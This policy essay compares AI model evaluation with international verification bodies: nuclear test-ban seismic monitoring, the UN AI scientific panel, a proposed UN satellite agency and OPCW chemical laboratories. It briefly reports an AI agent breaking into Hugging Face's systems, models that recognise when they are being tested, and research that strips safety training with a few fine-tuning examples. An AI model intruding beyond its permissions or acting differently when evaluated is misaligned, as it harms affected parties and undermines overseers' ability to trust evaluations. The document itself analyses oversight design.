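The idea of a shared scientific staff came largely from countries outside the two Cold War blocs. On 16 April 1962 Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic submitted a joint memorandum to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked over verifying a test ban, because Washington wanted inspections and Moscow regarded inspectors as spies.

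The eight proposed an international commission of a few highly qualified experts, possibly from non-aligned countries. It would process data from monitoring posts around the world and report on any explosion or suspicious event. States would have to supply facts that helped explain an event, and could invite the commission to visit. The nuclear powers didn't adopt the plan, and the ban they agreed the following year left out underground tests, the hardest kind to verify.

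In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the Geneva conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. It ran three large technical trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995, the last with a prototype data centre near Washington. The group had reached its fortieth session by March 1995, when it sent a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament. Negotiators, who finished the treaty a year later, could build on methods that scientists from both blocs had already tried.

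The commission proposed in 1962 would have had more say than the present secretariat, because it was supposed to report on whether an event looked suspicious. The treaty kept the pooled data but left that judgment to governments.

### North Korea, 12 February 2013

The system works best on a test like North Korea's on 12 February 2013. The explosion happened at 02:57:51 UTC, and the CTBTO put its magnitude at 4.9. More than 90 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. On the data centre's usual timetable, members would receive the first automatic list by about 04:00, the later lists by about 07:00 and 09:00, and the reviewed bulletin by 14 February. North Korea announced the test the same day.

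Evidence that the explosion was nuclear took much longer to arrive. Fifty-five days after the test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two radioactive forms of xenon. Their proportions fitted a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier, which matched the date of the test. Reactors also produce xenon, so the organisation described the result only as consistent with the test.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, has said the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But these were fairly easy cases, because the explosions were large, many stations recorded each one, and North Korea wanted the world to know about them.

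### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a "yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020", as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock much less. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others.

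Floyd responded the same day. According to the CTBTO's statement (2026), the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time in question, and later analysis had not changed that. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd in China's defence, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026).

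On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC on the day of the alleged test. He placed the event at Lop Nur, China's old test site, about 450 miles from the station. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," he said (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, NPR, 2026). He declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence. The station, PS23, belongs to the treaty's own network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), so every signatory was entitled to see the only evidence that the United States made public.

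In a second statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected "two very small seismic events" at 09:18, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from this data alone.

Both statements can be true, since a station can record a signal that nobody can identify as a test. But the first sounds as if it rules out a test, which the second does not do, so a government that had relied on the first had reason to feel misled. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds the change unexplained and suggests that the Americans and the secretariat may have been in contact. A simpler possibility is that analysts looked again once they had an exact time.

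The signals were not in the bulletin. Kitov found only one event listed in the region for that date, at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.87. A country that read the reviewed bulletins but never opened the raw data would have had no sign that anything happened at 09:18.

Kitov also reprocessed three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method, which searches for signals shaped like those of known events nearby. The method found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most fell in the daytime, which suggests mining and other industry. Human analysts had not checked them, and Kitov does not discuss the 09:18 signals separately. But his results show that small events are common in the area and that the standard bulletin misses most of them.

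### What the recordings could not settle

NORSAR, the foundation that acts as Norway's national data centre, found the signal independently and published its analysis on 19 February. The compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern, but small earthquakes can too, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the American claim (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

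The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, and SWP places it beneath the site, but Osugi calculates that the coordinates in Floyd's statement are well over 100 kilometres away. NORSAR warned that nobody could locate the event precisely from this data.

SWP suggests that the second signal came from the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. Something similar happened in North Korea in September 2017, when a smaller event followed a very large test by about eight minutes. However, the two positions that Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart, and the cavity would have collapsed at the site of the explosion. Either the explanation is wrong or the coordinates are too rough to test it.

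Osugi reports that NORSAR put the events at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, and SWP gives the State Department's estimate as 10 tonnes. Decoupling in hard rock might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 10-tonne signal could come from a bomb of 200 to 400 tonnes. SWP treats that larger figure as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, because permitted experiments are much smaller. Without decoupling, though, a quarry blast could produce the same signal. SWP's argument is close to circular, because the larger figure depends on decoupling, and the main reason to think the explosion was decoupled is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test.

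Nobody has announced finding radioactive gas from the event. That counts slightly in China's favour, because Kitov notes that gas tends to seep out through cracks in hard rock, and China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. But a very small or well-sealed explosion might release too little gas for a distant station to detect.

Under the treaty, a government in a dispute like this would have 48 hours to answer another's request for clarification, and a 51-member council could then send inspectors. Neither step is available until the treaty takes effect, and the accuser and the accused are both among the nine states whose ratification it still needs. Inspection might not have settled the matter anyway. The protocol limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across, too small to cover both of Floyd's positions, and some of the gases inspectors look for decay within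 months.

The shared data did not make outsiders accept the American finding. SWP concluded in August that the evidence was inconclusive but that Germany should take the possibility seriously. That still seems better than the argument over METR's redacted report on Anthropic, in which outsiders could only decide whom to trust. Norwegian seismologists could examine the same recording as the Americans and explain which parts of the claim it supported.

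### Who can use the data

Norway has specialised in this work for decades, and most signatories have nothing like NORSAR. It is hard to establish how many of the 187 signatories even have a working data centre. The CTBTO's communications network connects "more than 100" centres, but that figure includes tsunami warning centres as well as national data centres. Some signatories may get the data over the internet instead, and some that are connected may rarely look at it.

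In 2022 the organisation started a programme to close the gap. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes training, help with opening accounts, and equipment for the poorest countries, landlocked developing countries and small islands. The European Union and Monaco have helped pay for it. By the end of 2025, 13 signatories had created or reactivated their secure accounts, 17 had set up or revived a data centre, and 19 had received equipment. Somalia and Latvia set up centres in 2025, and staff installed systems in Djibouti, Eswatini, Solomon Islands, the Gambia and Yemen.

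These gains are useful, but they also show how long a formal right can go unused. Seventeen countries still needed a data centre set up or revived 25 years after the treaty opened for signature. Latvia is a member of the European Union, so poverty is not the only cause. A country with few earthquakes and no nuclear neighbour may have more useful work for its seismologists. The secretariat is now studying how much the new centres use the data, which its count of equipment delivered doesn't measure.

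Countries also differ in how well they can keep their own stations running. Host countries have to pay for the upkeep of auxiliary stations, which the CTBTO calls a significant challenge for developing countries without an established maintenance programme. Two Indonesian stations resumed operating in 2025 after outside help. A few technically strong members supply much of the analysis software. The United States supplied the basis for a new analysts' interface, France helped develop the infrasound software, and Norway supplied a tool for tracking the smallest event the network could detect.

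A country with no experts depends on the secretariat's summary. In February 2026 that meant Floyd's two press statements, which were issued 11 days apart and left different impressions. The rule that governments must judge for themselves works well for Norway, but it can leave a government with nobody to ask unable to form a judgement.

### Could there be a data centre for AI?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so seismic stations there can detect it without the cooperation of the government responsible. China can interfere with stations on its own territory, but not with one in Kazakhstan. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* says that a 2020 US report accused China of blocking access to its seismic sensors. But if an American developer discovers that an unreleased model can break into power companies' systems, Kenya has no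 instrument that can detect this. The model is on a private server, so outsiders learn only what the developer or its government tells them.

When a model causes trouble outside the laboratory, it does leave some evidence there. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 presumably left traces on that company's computers, which OpenAI didn't control. Such traces are the closest thing AI has to a seismic signal, but they appear only after something has gone wrong, and the victim may not want to publish them either.

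The lack of an outside signal also makes missing data harder to interpret. The seismic stations run continuously, so if they pick up nothing, members can be fairly sure that nobody has set off an explosion well above 500 tonnes without elaborate concealment. (Floyd admitted in April 2026 that his organisation was "way less confident" below that level, according to Rudaw.) A lack of worrying results in an AI data centre would prove nothing, because a developer could run ten tests and deposit only the three with reassuring results. Members could reduce this problem by making developers register each important test before running it, so that a missing result would be visible. They would still have to take the developer's word that it had run no unregistered tests.

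AI results are also harder to compare. Seismologists have measured explosions for decades, and the underlying physics stays the same, whereas AI models change with each release and their scores depend on how evaluators ran the test. It would also be risky to send 187 countries the log of a successful cyberattack, while seismic readings are fairly safe to share.

A data centre for AI would therefore need a law or an agreement to make developers and testing institutes hand over their records, and it would have to sort the records by how dangerous they are. Much could still go to every member on equal terms:

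- **Scores.** Each score would come with the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. Most of this is low-risk, and governments could compare one model with the next. On its own it resembles the seismic bulletin, because members would have to trust whoever did the scoring.
- **Test logs.** These are the equivalent of the raw data. In the 2025 joint exercise, people disagreed with the AI judges in 15% to 41% of cases. A member that reread 50 logs scored by the best of those judges would expect to find seven or eight disputed results, and would almost certainly find at least one. The score alone would reveal none of them. Logs of fraud tests or failed attempts could mostly go to everyone after a check, but members might have to read successful cyberattacks under supervision.
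- **Incident reports.** A first notice could give the time, the model, what it did and who was affected, with a fuller report to follow. The data centre in Vienna works in much the same way, sending out a rough list within an hour and a corrected one within two days. Details of an unpatched flaw would have to wait until someone had fixed it.

Every member should receive the results of AI model tests at the same time. Under a rule like the one in Article IV of the test ban treaty, Kenya would get the results on the same day as Britain, though it would not get the model itself.

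The staff of an AI data centre could also follow the nuclear example and avoid declaring a model safe or dangerous. That might make it easier for the United States and China to take part, since neither would be accepting an international body's verdict on its own companies. But it would do little for a government without evaluators. Such a government should be able to ask the staff to rescore a set of logs or explain a result, as treaty members can ask for a special study of an event. The staff should choose their words more carefully than Floyd did in his first statement, and distinguish "we found nothing" from "we could not have found it".

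Governments could start sharing test data before they finish a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts exchanged data for two decades before there was a test ban to verify, and today's monitoring network operates even though the ban is not in force. The international network of AI institutes has already run three joint exercises, which is roughly how the seismologists started. However, the seismologists' group included both rival blocs, while the AI network does not include China. The AI network's members could begin by giving one another, and any other government that asked, the full logs from tests of open models, which attackers can already download and test in the same way.

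## The UN's AI panel and the older plan for a UN satellite agency

The data centre in Vienna gives its members evidence and leaves the judgement to them, whereas the 40 experts on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI tell governments what existing research shows. The panel has no testers and no right to see anything a developer keeps private. In 1978 France proposed a UN body that would eventually gather its own evidence, using satellites to check arms agreements. Most governments voted to study the idea, but the UN never set up the agency.

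### How the UN chose its experts

A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote, so the United States let it pass at that stage.

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates.

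The chosen members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each. Sorted into the UN's regional groups, with the United States counted among the Western states, they divide like this:

| Regional group | Member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |

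Western states are still overrepresented, but the panel is far more mixed than the group of countries that build frontier models. Only four of its 40 members come from the two leading powers.

The United States objected when the list reached the General Assembly in February 2026, and asked for a recorded vote. Euronews (2026) reported that the Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position.

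The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The Inquirer reported that she also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Her objection to the UN dictating governance is a little odd, because the panel's reports must not prescribe policy.

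### What the panel may see

The resolution calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Members may consult outside experts informally but must not address military AI. The resolution does not authorize them to test models, and it does not require developers or governments to show them unpublished results. A company could volunteer a private briefing, but the panel would learn only what the company chose to share.

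The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), says that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

If a government had asked the panel in December 2026 how worried it should be about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed, the panel's members could have explained the public statements better than most officials, but they could not have asked to see the attack.

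### The first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in Madrid. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. They described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Seven working groups wrote drafts that every member could read. No member could veto the text. At the end, each member could sign off or register a disagreement for the report to state, and none registered one.

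Ressa warned that consensus pulls a text towards the centre, so governments should read the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This advice is useful for an excluded state, because a danger missing from the report may be one the members thought unimportant or one too few of them agreed about.

The report's main finding is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, with another 15% in China. Little of this was new to specialists. Ressa said the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired. The list of signatories may be more valuable than the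 findings to a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta. Scientists from China, Russia, the United States, Iran and Israel broadly agreed with the findings, which makes it harder to dismiss a warning as one side's propaganda.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The July text cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The panel can issue shorter briefs between reports. The topics it has named so far include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but none is specifically about the abilities of new frontier models. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

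A week after the panel's report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that readers couldn't tell how the panel had handled disagreement or chosen its priorities. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so the criticism did not come from hostility to the idea of having one. They also noted that the report criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This seems right, but it is hard to see what other evidence the panel could have used. The doubling estimate comes from METR, which relies on the developers for access.

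Their complaint about smoothed-over disagreement is compatible with Bengio's account. A member who gets a sentence softened during drafting has no reason to dissent at the end, so readers never learn about the disagreement. Their claim that the report neglects everyday harms is weaker, since the report has long passages on children, languages and human rights.

### Staff and money

The UN doesn't appear to have published a budget for the panel. The founding resolution tells the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. Although 117 governments voted for the panel, the report names only three as donors (Germany, Japan and Spain), along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. It doesn't say how much each gave.

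The report credits 21 secretariat staff, nine of whom are rapporteurs from other UN bodies. The secretariat in Vienna had about 16 times as many staff in 2025. The comparison is a bit unfair, because reading papers costs much less than running seismic stations, but it gives an idea of how much the panel would have to grow before it could test anything.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the secretariat because the office has its own policies to promote. A partial firewall already exists, since three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration.

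### What governments wanted from it

Nearly every delegation at the June briefing praised the panel, though no American spoke. The report wasn't out yet, so the speeches are evidence of what governments hoped for, but little evidence of whether they would believe an unwelcome finding.

Several excluded states described the dependence that the panel is supposed to reduce. Morocco's delegate said that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems, and asked for independent assessments. Kenya's delegate wanted models that outsiders could audit. But no delegation proposed that the panel test models itself.

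Many governments were at least as interested in development. India asked the panel to stick strictly to its mandate and give AI's benefits equal attention. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for concrete recommendations on access to technology and finance, and China hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" ones. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. He is probably right, but this means the panel must disappoint some of its keenest supporters.

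### France's plan for a satellite agency

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union used spy satellites to check compliance with their arms agreements. Almost no other state could do this, so the rest had to take the superpowers' word about who was keeping a treaty. On 25 May 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency at the UN, saying that disarmament should take place "under the control of all and for the benefit of all" (quoted in Dupuy, *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*). A memorandum from the French Government (1978) described the agency in more detail and noted that observation satellites, particularly military ones, had already become very precise.

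That December the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the plan. Eighteen states abstained, including both superpowers, according to *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn, 1986). A group of government experts met twice in Geneva in 1979 under a French chairman and reached unanimous preliminary conclusions. More than 30 states then sponsored a resolution for a fuller study. They included Canada and Sweden but also India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, none of which had spy satellites.

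The experts met three more times in 1980, and their work appeared as the United Nations' *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (1983). The plan had three stages:

- **An interpretation centre.** Analysts would study images that member states' satellites had taken and that those states agreed to hand over.
- **Ground stations.** The agency would receive data straight from other countries' satellites, so that the owners had less chance to pick out the convenient pictures.
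- **Its own satellites.** The agency would choose what to photograph and when.

Each stage would cost more than the last and make the agency less dependent on the states it might have to check. The experts expected the agency to cost well under 1% of the world's yearly military spending, which was then around $500 billion, so the ceiling was about $5 billion a year. The comparison was useful for showing that the world could afford the agency, but it didn't give a finance ministry much help in deciding what to pay.

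The superpowers had little to gain from the agency. They already had satellite images, and an agency would have let others examine their bases and dispute their accusations. The Soviet Union generally held that monitoring should be part of a particular disarmament treaty, but the agency was to be set up before there was any treaty for it to verify. The United States preferred to leave verification to the parties to each agreement, and it closely guarded its best images because they revealed how good its cameras were.

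Without the superpowers, the first stage would have had few useful images to interpret. The other supporters could have gone straight to the third stage and paid for satellites themselves, but that would have been far more expensive than voting for a study, which had cost them nothing. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, still called for a feasibility study of a revived agency after the Cold War.

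### How far commercial satellites filled the gap

In 1981 France was also building SPOT, a civilian observation satellite. Hubert Curien, the head of the French space agency, pointed to SPOT when he said that the superpowers no longer had a monopoly on high-quality observation from space, according to *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981). SPOT went into orbit in 1986 and its pictures went on sale, but they were only sharp enough to show an airfield, not a truck. In 1999 an American company began selling images that could show trucks.

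Outsiders can now make important discoveries with commercial satellite images. In 2021 American researchers used them to find more than a hundred missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert, without needing permission from either government. Parts of the French plan also now exist under other names. In 1993 Western European governments opened a shared centre in Spain for interpreting satellite images, and the centre now belongs to the European Union. The UN also has a small satellite centre, which mostly maps disasters and war damage.

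Buyers still depend on sellers and on the sellers' governments. In 2001 the US government bought up the rights to the sharpest commercial pictures of Afghanistan during its war there. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying, then restored access within days. This looks a lot like what happened to users of Fable 5 in June 2026. But several countries now sell satellite images, so a customer that one government cuts off can often find another supplier.

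Commercial satellites therefore met much of the need for images but did less to provide a shared judgement of what they showed. A state without analysts can buy an image of a suspicious building and still not know what the building is.

### Open-weight models as a partial substitute

Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, seem to play a similar role in AI. An evaluator in Nairobi can examine one as deeply as one in London can, and nobody can take back the downloaded copy. The developer isn't involved, so it can't watch the tests or edit the report.

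But a commercial satellite photographs the actual missile site, whereas an open model is only a stand-in for the closed one that worries people.

An open model can still provide indirect evidence as a stand-in for a closed one. Open models tend to follow the best closed ones by some months, so a state can check an American warning late. Suppose American officials say in March that a closed model can break into a certain kind of company network. If an open model of similar strength appears in October and does the same in an Indonesian test, both the March warning and the next one look more credible. If it fails, the evaluators have learned less, because the two models may differ. Either way, the result comes too late for Indonesian banks, which would have needed to act in March.

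Attackers can download the same models. The United Nations report says developers can do almost nothing to limit misuse of a model once its weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The same method worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune, so keeping weights private doesn't remove the problem. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models would push users towards unmonitored channels and leave poorer countries more dependent.

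Those countries may also lack the computers to run the largest open models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, according to research that Gomes cites. States can rent computing power abroad at a modest price, but they would again depend on a foreign supplier that could cut off the service. Developers can also stop publishing weights at any time, which could leave a state that builds its evaluation programme on open models with only the older ones.

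### Proposals for an agency with its own testers

*Governing AI for Humanity* has a section headed "An international AI agency?", but does not recommend creating one yet. The advisory body thought that if the risks became more serious, states might need an institution with monitoring and verification powers.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and proposes an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear technology. The AI agency would grow out of the network of national institutes. It would start by running evaluations, then develop common safeguards, monitor whether states kept to them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. States would have to accept the safeguards to import the most advanced chips. Gomes also wants a body somewhat like the nuclear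 agency, supported by chips that can prove what they are running.

The nuclear agency is an awkward model for excluded states, though. Its compulsory inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only as far as they choose. An AI agency built the same way could inspect a data centre in Brazil but would need US permission to inspect one in California. Belfield's incentive, the threat of losing access to advanced chips, has the same bias. It could persuade Indonesia to admit inspectors, but not the United States, which controls much of the chip supply.

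An AI agency would also gain less from having its own staff than the satellite agency France proposed would have gained from having its own satellites. A satellite can photograph a base without anyone's permission, and by the 1980s states broadly accepted the practice. Testers need permission to examine a closed model, so an AI agency would first need a right of access in a treaty or in the laws of enough large markets.

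It could do some useful work earlier with a small team that tested open models, rescored logs from national institutes, and repeated published tests on models already on sale. Every member would then have somebody to ask. The data centre in Vienna fills that role only to a limited extent, and the scientific panel can answer only from the literature.

### Staff, votes and the host country

Such an agency would struggle to recruit, because AI companies pay far more than the UN does. The quickest solution is secondment, in which national institutes lend staff and keep paying them. Britain's institute could supply people who have tested dozens of models. But seconded testers have careers to return to at home, and their governments may want to know what the agency found. In the 1990s, the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq relied heavily on staff lent by governments, and in 1999 American newspapers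 reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy. The inspectors' credibility never recovered, and the body that replaced them hired its inspectors as UN employees.

An AI agency could use seconded staff to train others and design tests, and have its own employees handle restricted models and sign the findings. This would slow its start. The agency should also prevent any country from supplying most of a team that tests that country's models.

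Voting rules matter most when a finding embarrasses a powerful state. Suppose the agency has a board of 35 states. If two-thirds must vote to publish a report, any 12 can block it, and the United States or China could probably persuade 11 others to join it. If the staff publish unless two-thirds vote to withhold the report, a government that wants to suppress it needs 24 votes. The second rule is much better for excluded states. It would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, with a time limit so that the exception couldn't be used to withhold findings indefinitely.

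The scientific panel has no such board. Governments can't edit its text, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. But they can decide whether the scientific panel continues. The General Assembly may review the panel's terms at the session that opens in September 2027, well before the first members' three years are up.

As with a regional institute, the host country would have some influence over staff and visas, but only limited control over access to models. An agency in either New York or Geneva would have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because the American directive applied to foreigners everywhere. Geneva still looks better for reassuring people who distrust Washington, and scientists whom the United States might turn away could attend.

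### If a leading power stays out

The United States has said that it won't cede authority over AI to international bodies, so an agency should expect to begin without American cooperation. It could still test plenty of models, but many of the best open ones are Chinese, so it would publish detailed accounts of the flaws in Chinese models and very little about unreleased American ones. China might reasonably complain, and Chinese developers would have another reason to stop publishing weights.

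China has proposed its own centre, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. As first presented, the organization would share technology, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules. China's delegate emphasised much the same aims at the June 2026 briefing, calling for more open-source AI and help with skills, and saying the world did not want an "AI Iron curtain".

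This could appeal to many excluded states because they might get training, computing power and models they can keep, which the UN panel can't offer. But the original proposal gave members no right to test Chinese developers' unreleased models, so it would help them use AI more than it would help them judge it. American developers would be very unlikely to send a restricted model to Shanghai. A warning from Shanghai about an American model would also have the same credibility problem as an American warning about a Chinese one.

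A country could join both a Chinese-led body and a UN one. Somebody would have to persuade the two bodies to use the same test, but if they ran it separately on the same open model and got similar results, a government that trusted neither completely would have good reason to believe those results.

### Building models together instead

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue in *Access is Not Safety* that mid-sized economies should build frontier models together rather than ask for access to other developers' models. They say that access granted by a private company and revocable by a foreign government leaves Europe dependent, and that even secure access would give Europe no say in how developers train and control their models. They propose that a few countries start by pooling computing power, energy, data and researchers, and admit others later. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon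 electricity and engineers.

Members would then have a model that Washington couldn't switch off directly, and their evaluators could examine it throughout training with access to the weights. No other remedy gives an outside state as much control and access. Building the model would also train people who understood frontier models from working on one and could judge claims about other companies' models better than they can now.

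The main obstacle is scale. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain through 2030. New methods let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has demonstrated the most promising ones at the size of the largest models. A partnership could share its members' chips but would still have to buy more, mostly from American designers.

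It would also be expensive. In 2024, Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon. The money for a single $1 billion run would fund the 20-person regional institute described earlier for about 300 years. A training run and an institute serve different purposes, but a government that mainly wants to know whether a foreign model is dangerous should fund the institute first.

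Owning a model wouldn't settle that question anyway. Evaluators might learn from a European model how a certain ability develops, but not what Anthropic's next model can do. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a partnership wouldn't automatically be safer than a company, and billions of dollars of its governments' money would depend on a favourable test result. Countries too poor to join would have one more developer to ask for access. They could at least ask early, while the founders still need political support, and get outside evaluators' right of access written into the partnership's charter.

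## Chemical weapons laboratories that share and rotate the work

An international body can also check a disputed claim by using testers from outside the organisation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the 193-member treaty that bans chemical weapons. When it needs to identify a suspicious chemical, it sends samples to national laboratories that have passed its tests. In 2018 four of them confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that had poisoned three people in Salisbury, England. Russia, which Britain blamed, rejected the result, but in November 2019 it joined a consensus to put chemicals of that type under the treaty's strictest controls.

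### Exams, grades and suspensions

A laboratory in any member state can apply to become a designated laboratory, which the OPCW trusts with real samples. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that candidates typically begin with a basic competency test before taking official proficiency tests. There are separate tests for environmental samples, such as soil, and biomedical samples, such as blood. Candidates also need outside accreditation of their quality controls.

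In an environmental test, one laboratory adds chemicals to ordinary material and ships it to the others. Each participant gets two sets, according to a presentation by Atas. Each set contains the spiked sample, a blank (similar material with nothing added) and a control that contains chemicals for checking the analysis. Nobody tells the participants what is in the sample, and the list of possible chemicals is practically endless. Under the OPCW's test criteria, participants have 15 days to report and should identify each chemical by at least two different techniques.

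A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there, or if it reports late. To earn and keep designation, it needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests, so it can miss at most one chemical across all three. Failing laboratories for false positives makes sense, because a false positive in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a government.

Designated laboratories normally have to take a test every calendar year. If one fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and either way stops sending it real samples. Suspensions are fairly common. Six of the OPCW's 22 environmental laboratories were under suspension in March 2020 (OPCW, 2020), as were four of 29 in March 2026 (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). Judging by the published grades, those four are in India, Japan, Poland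 and Romania.

Laboratories also take turns running the tests. For a 2024 test, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the results, according to the OPCW (2025). The participants included laboratories from the United States, Russia, China, Germany and Japan. The German laboratory got a B and the Japanese one a C. For a biomedical test in 2026, the OPCW (2025) assigned Britain to prepare the test and a Chinese military laboratory to evaluate it. Preparing a test can take months of quality checks, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

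### Where the laboratories are

Sorted into the UN's regional groups, the 29 environmental laboratories divide like this:

| Regional group | Laboratories | States | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network includes China, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, so it is politically much broader than the group of institutes that test AI models together. But an African government that doubts a result has no designated laboratory on its own continent to ask.

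The OPCW has been trying to change this. It pairs candidates with experienced laboratories, and the two exchange staff for hands-on training. In 2021 and 2022 it also ran courses for African and Latin American laboratories that wanted designation. Four years after the African course, Africa still had no designated laboratory. In October 2026 the OPCW invited African members to apply for a research fellowship on analysing biological toxins, a call listed in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. One fellowship can train a chemist, but a laboratory also needs equipment, accreditation and several years of good results to be designated.

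### Salisbury, from sample to report

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey. Porton Down analysed samples, and on 12 March the British government announced that the poison belonged to the Novichok family, which the Soviet Union had developed, and that Russia was very probably responsible. Britain then asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

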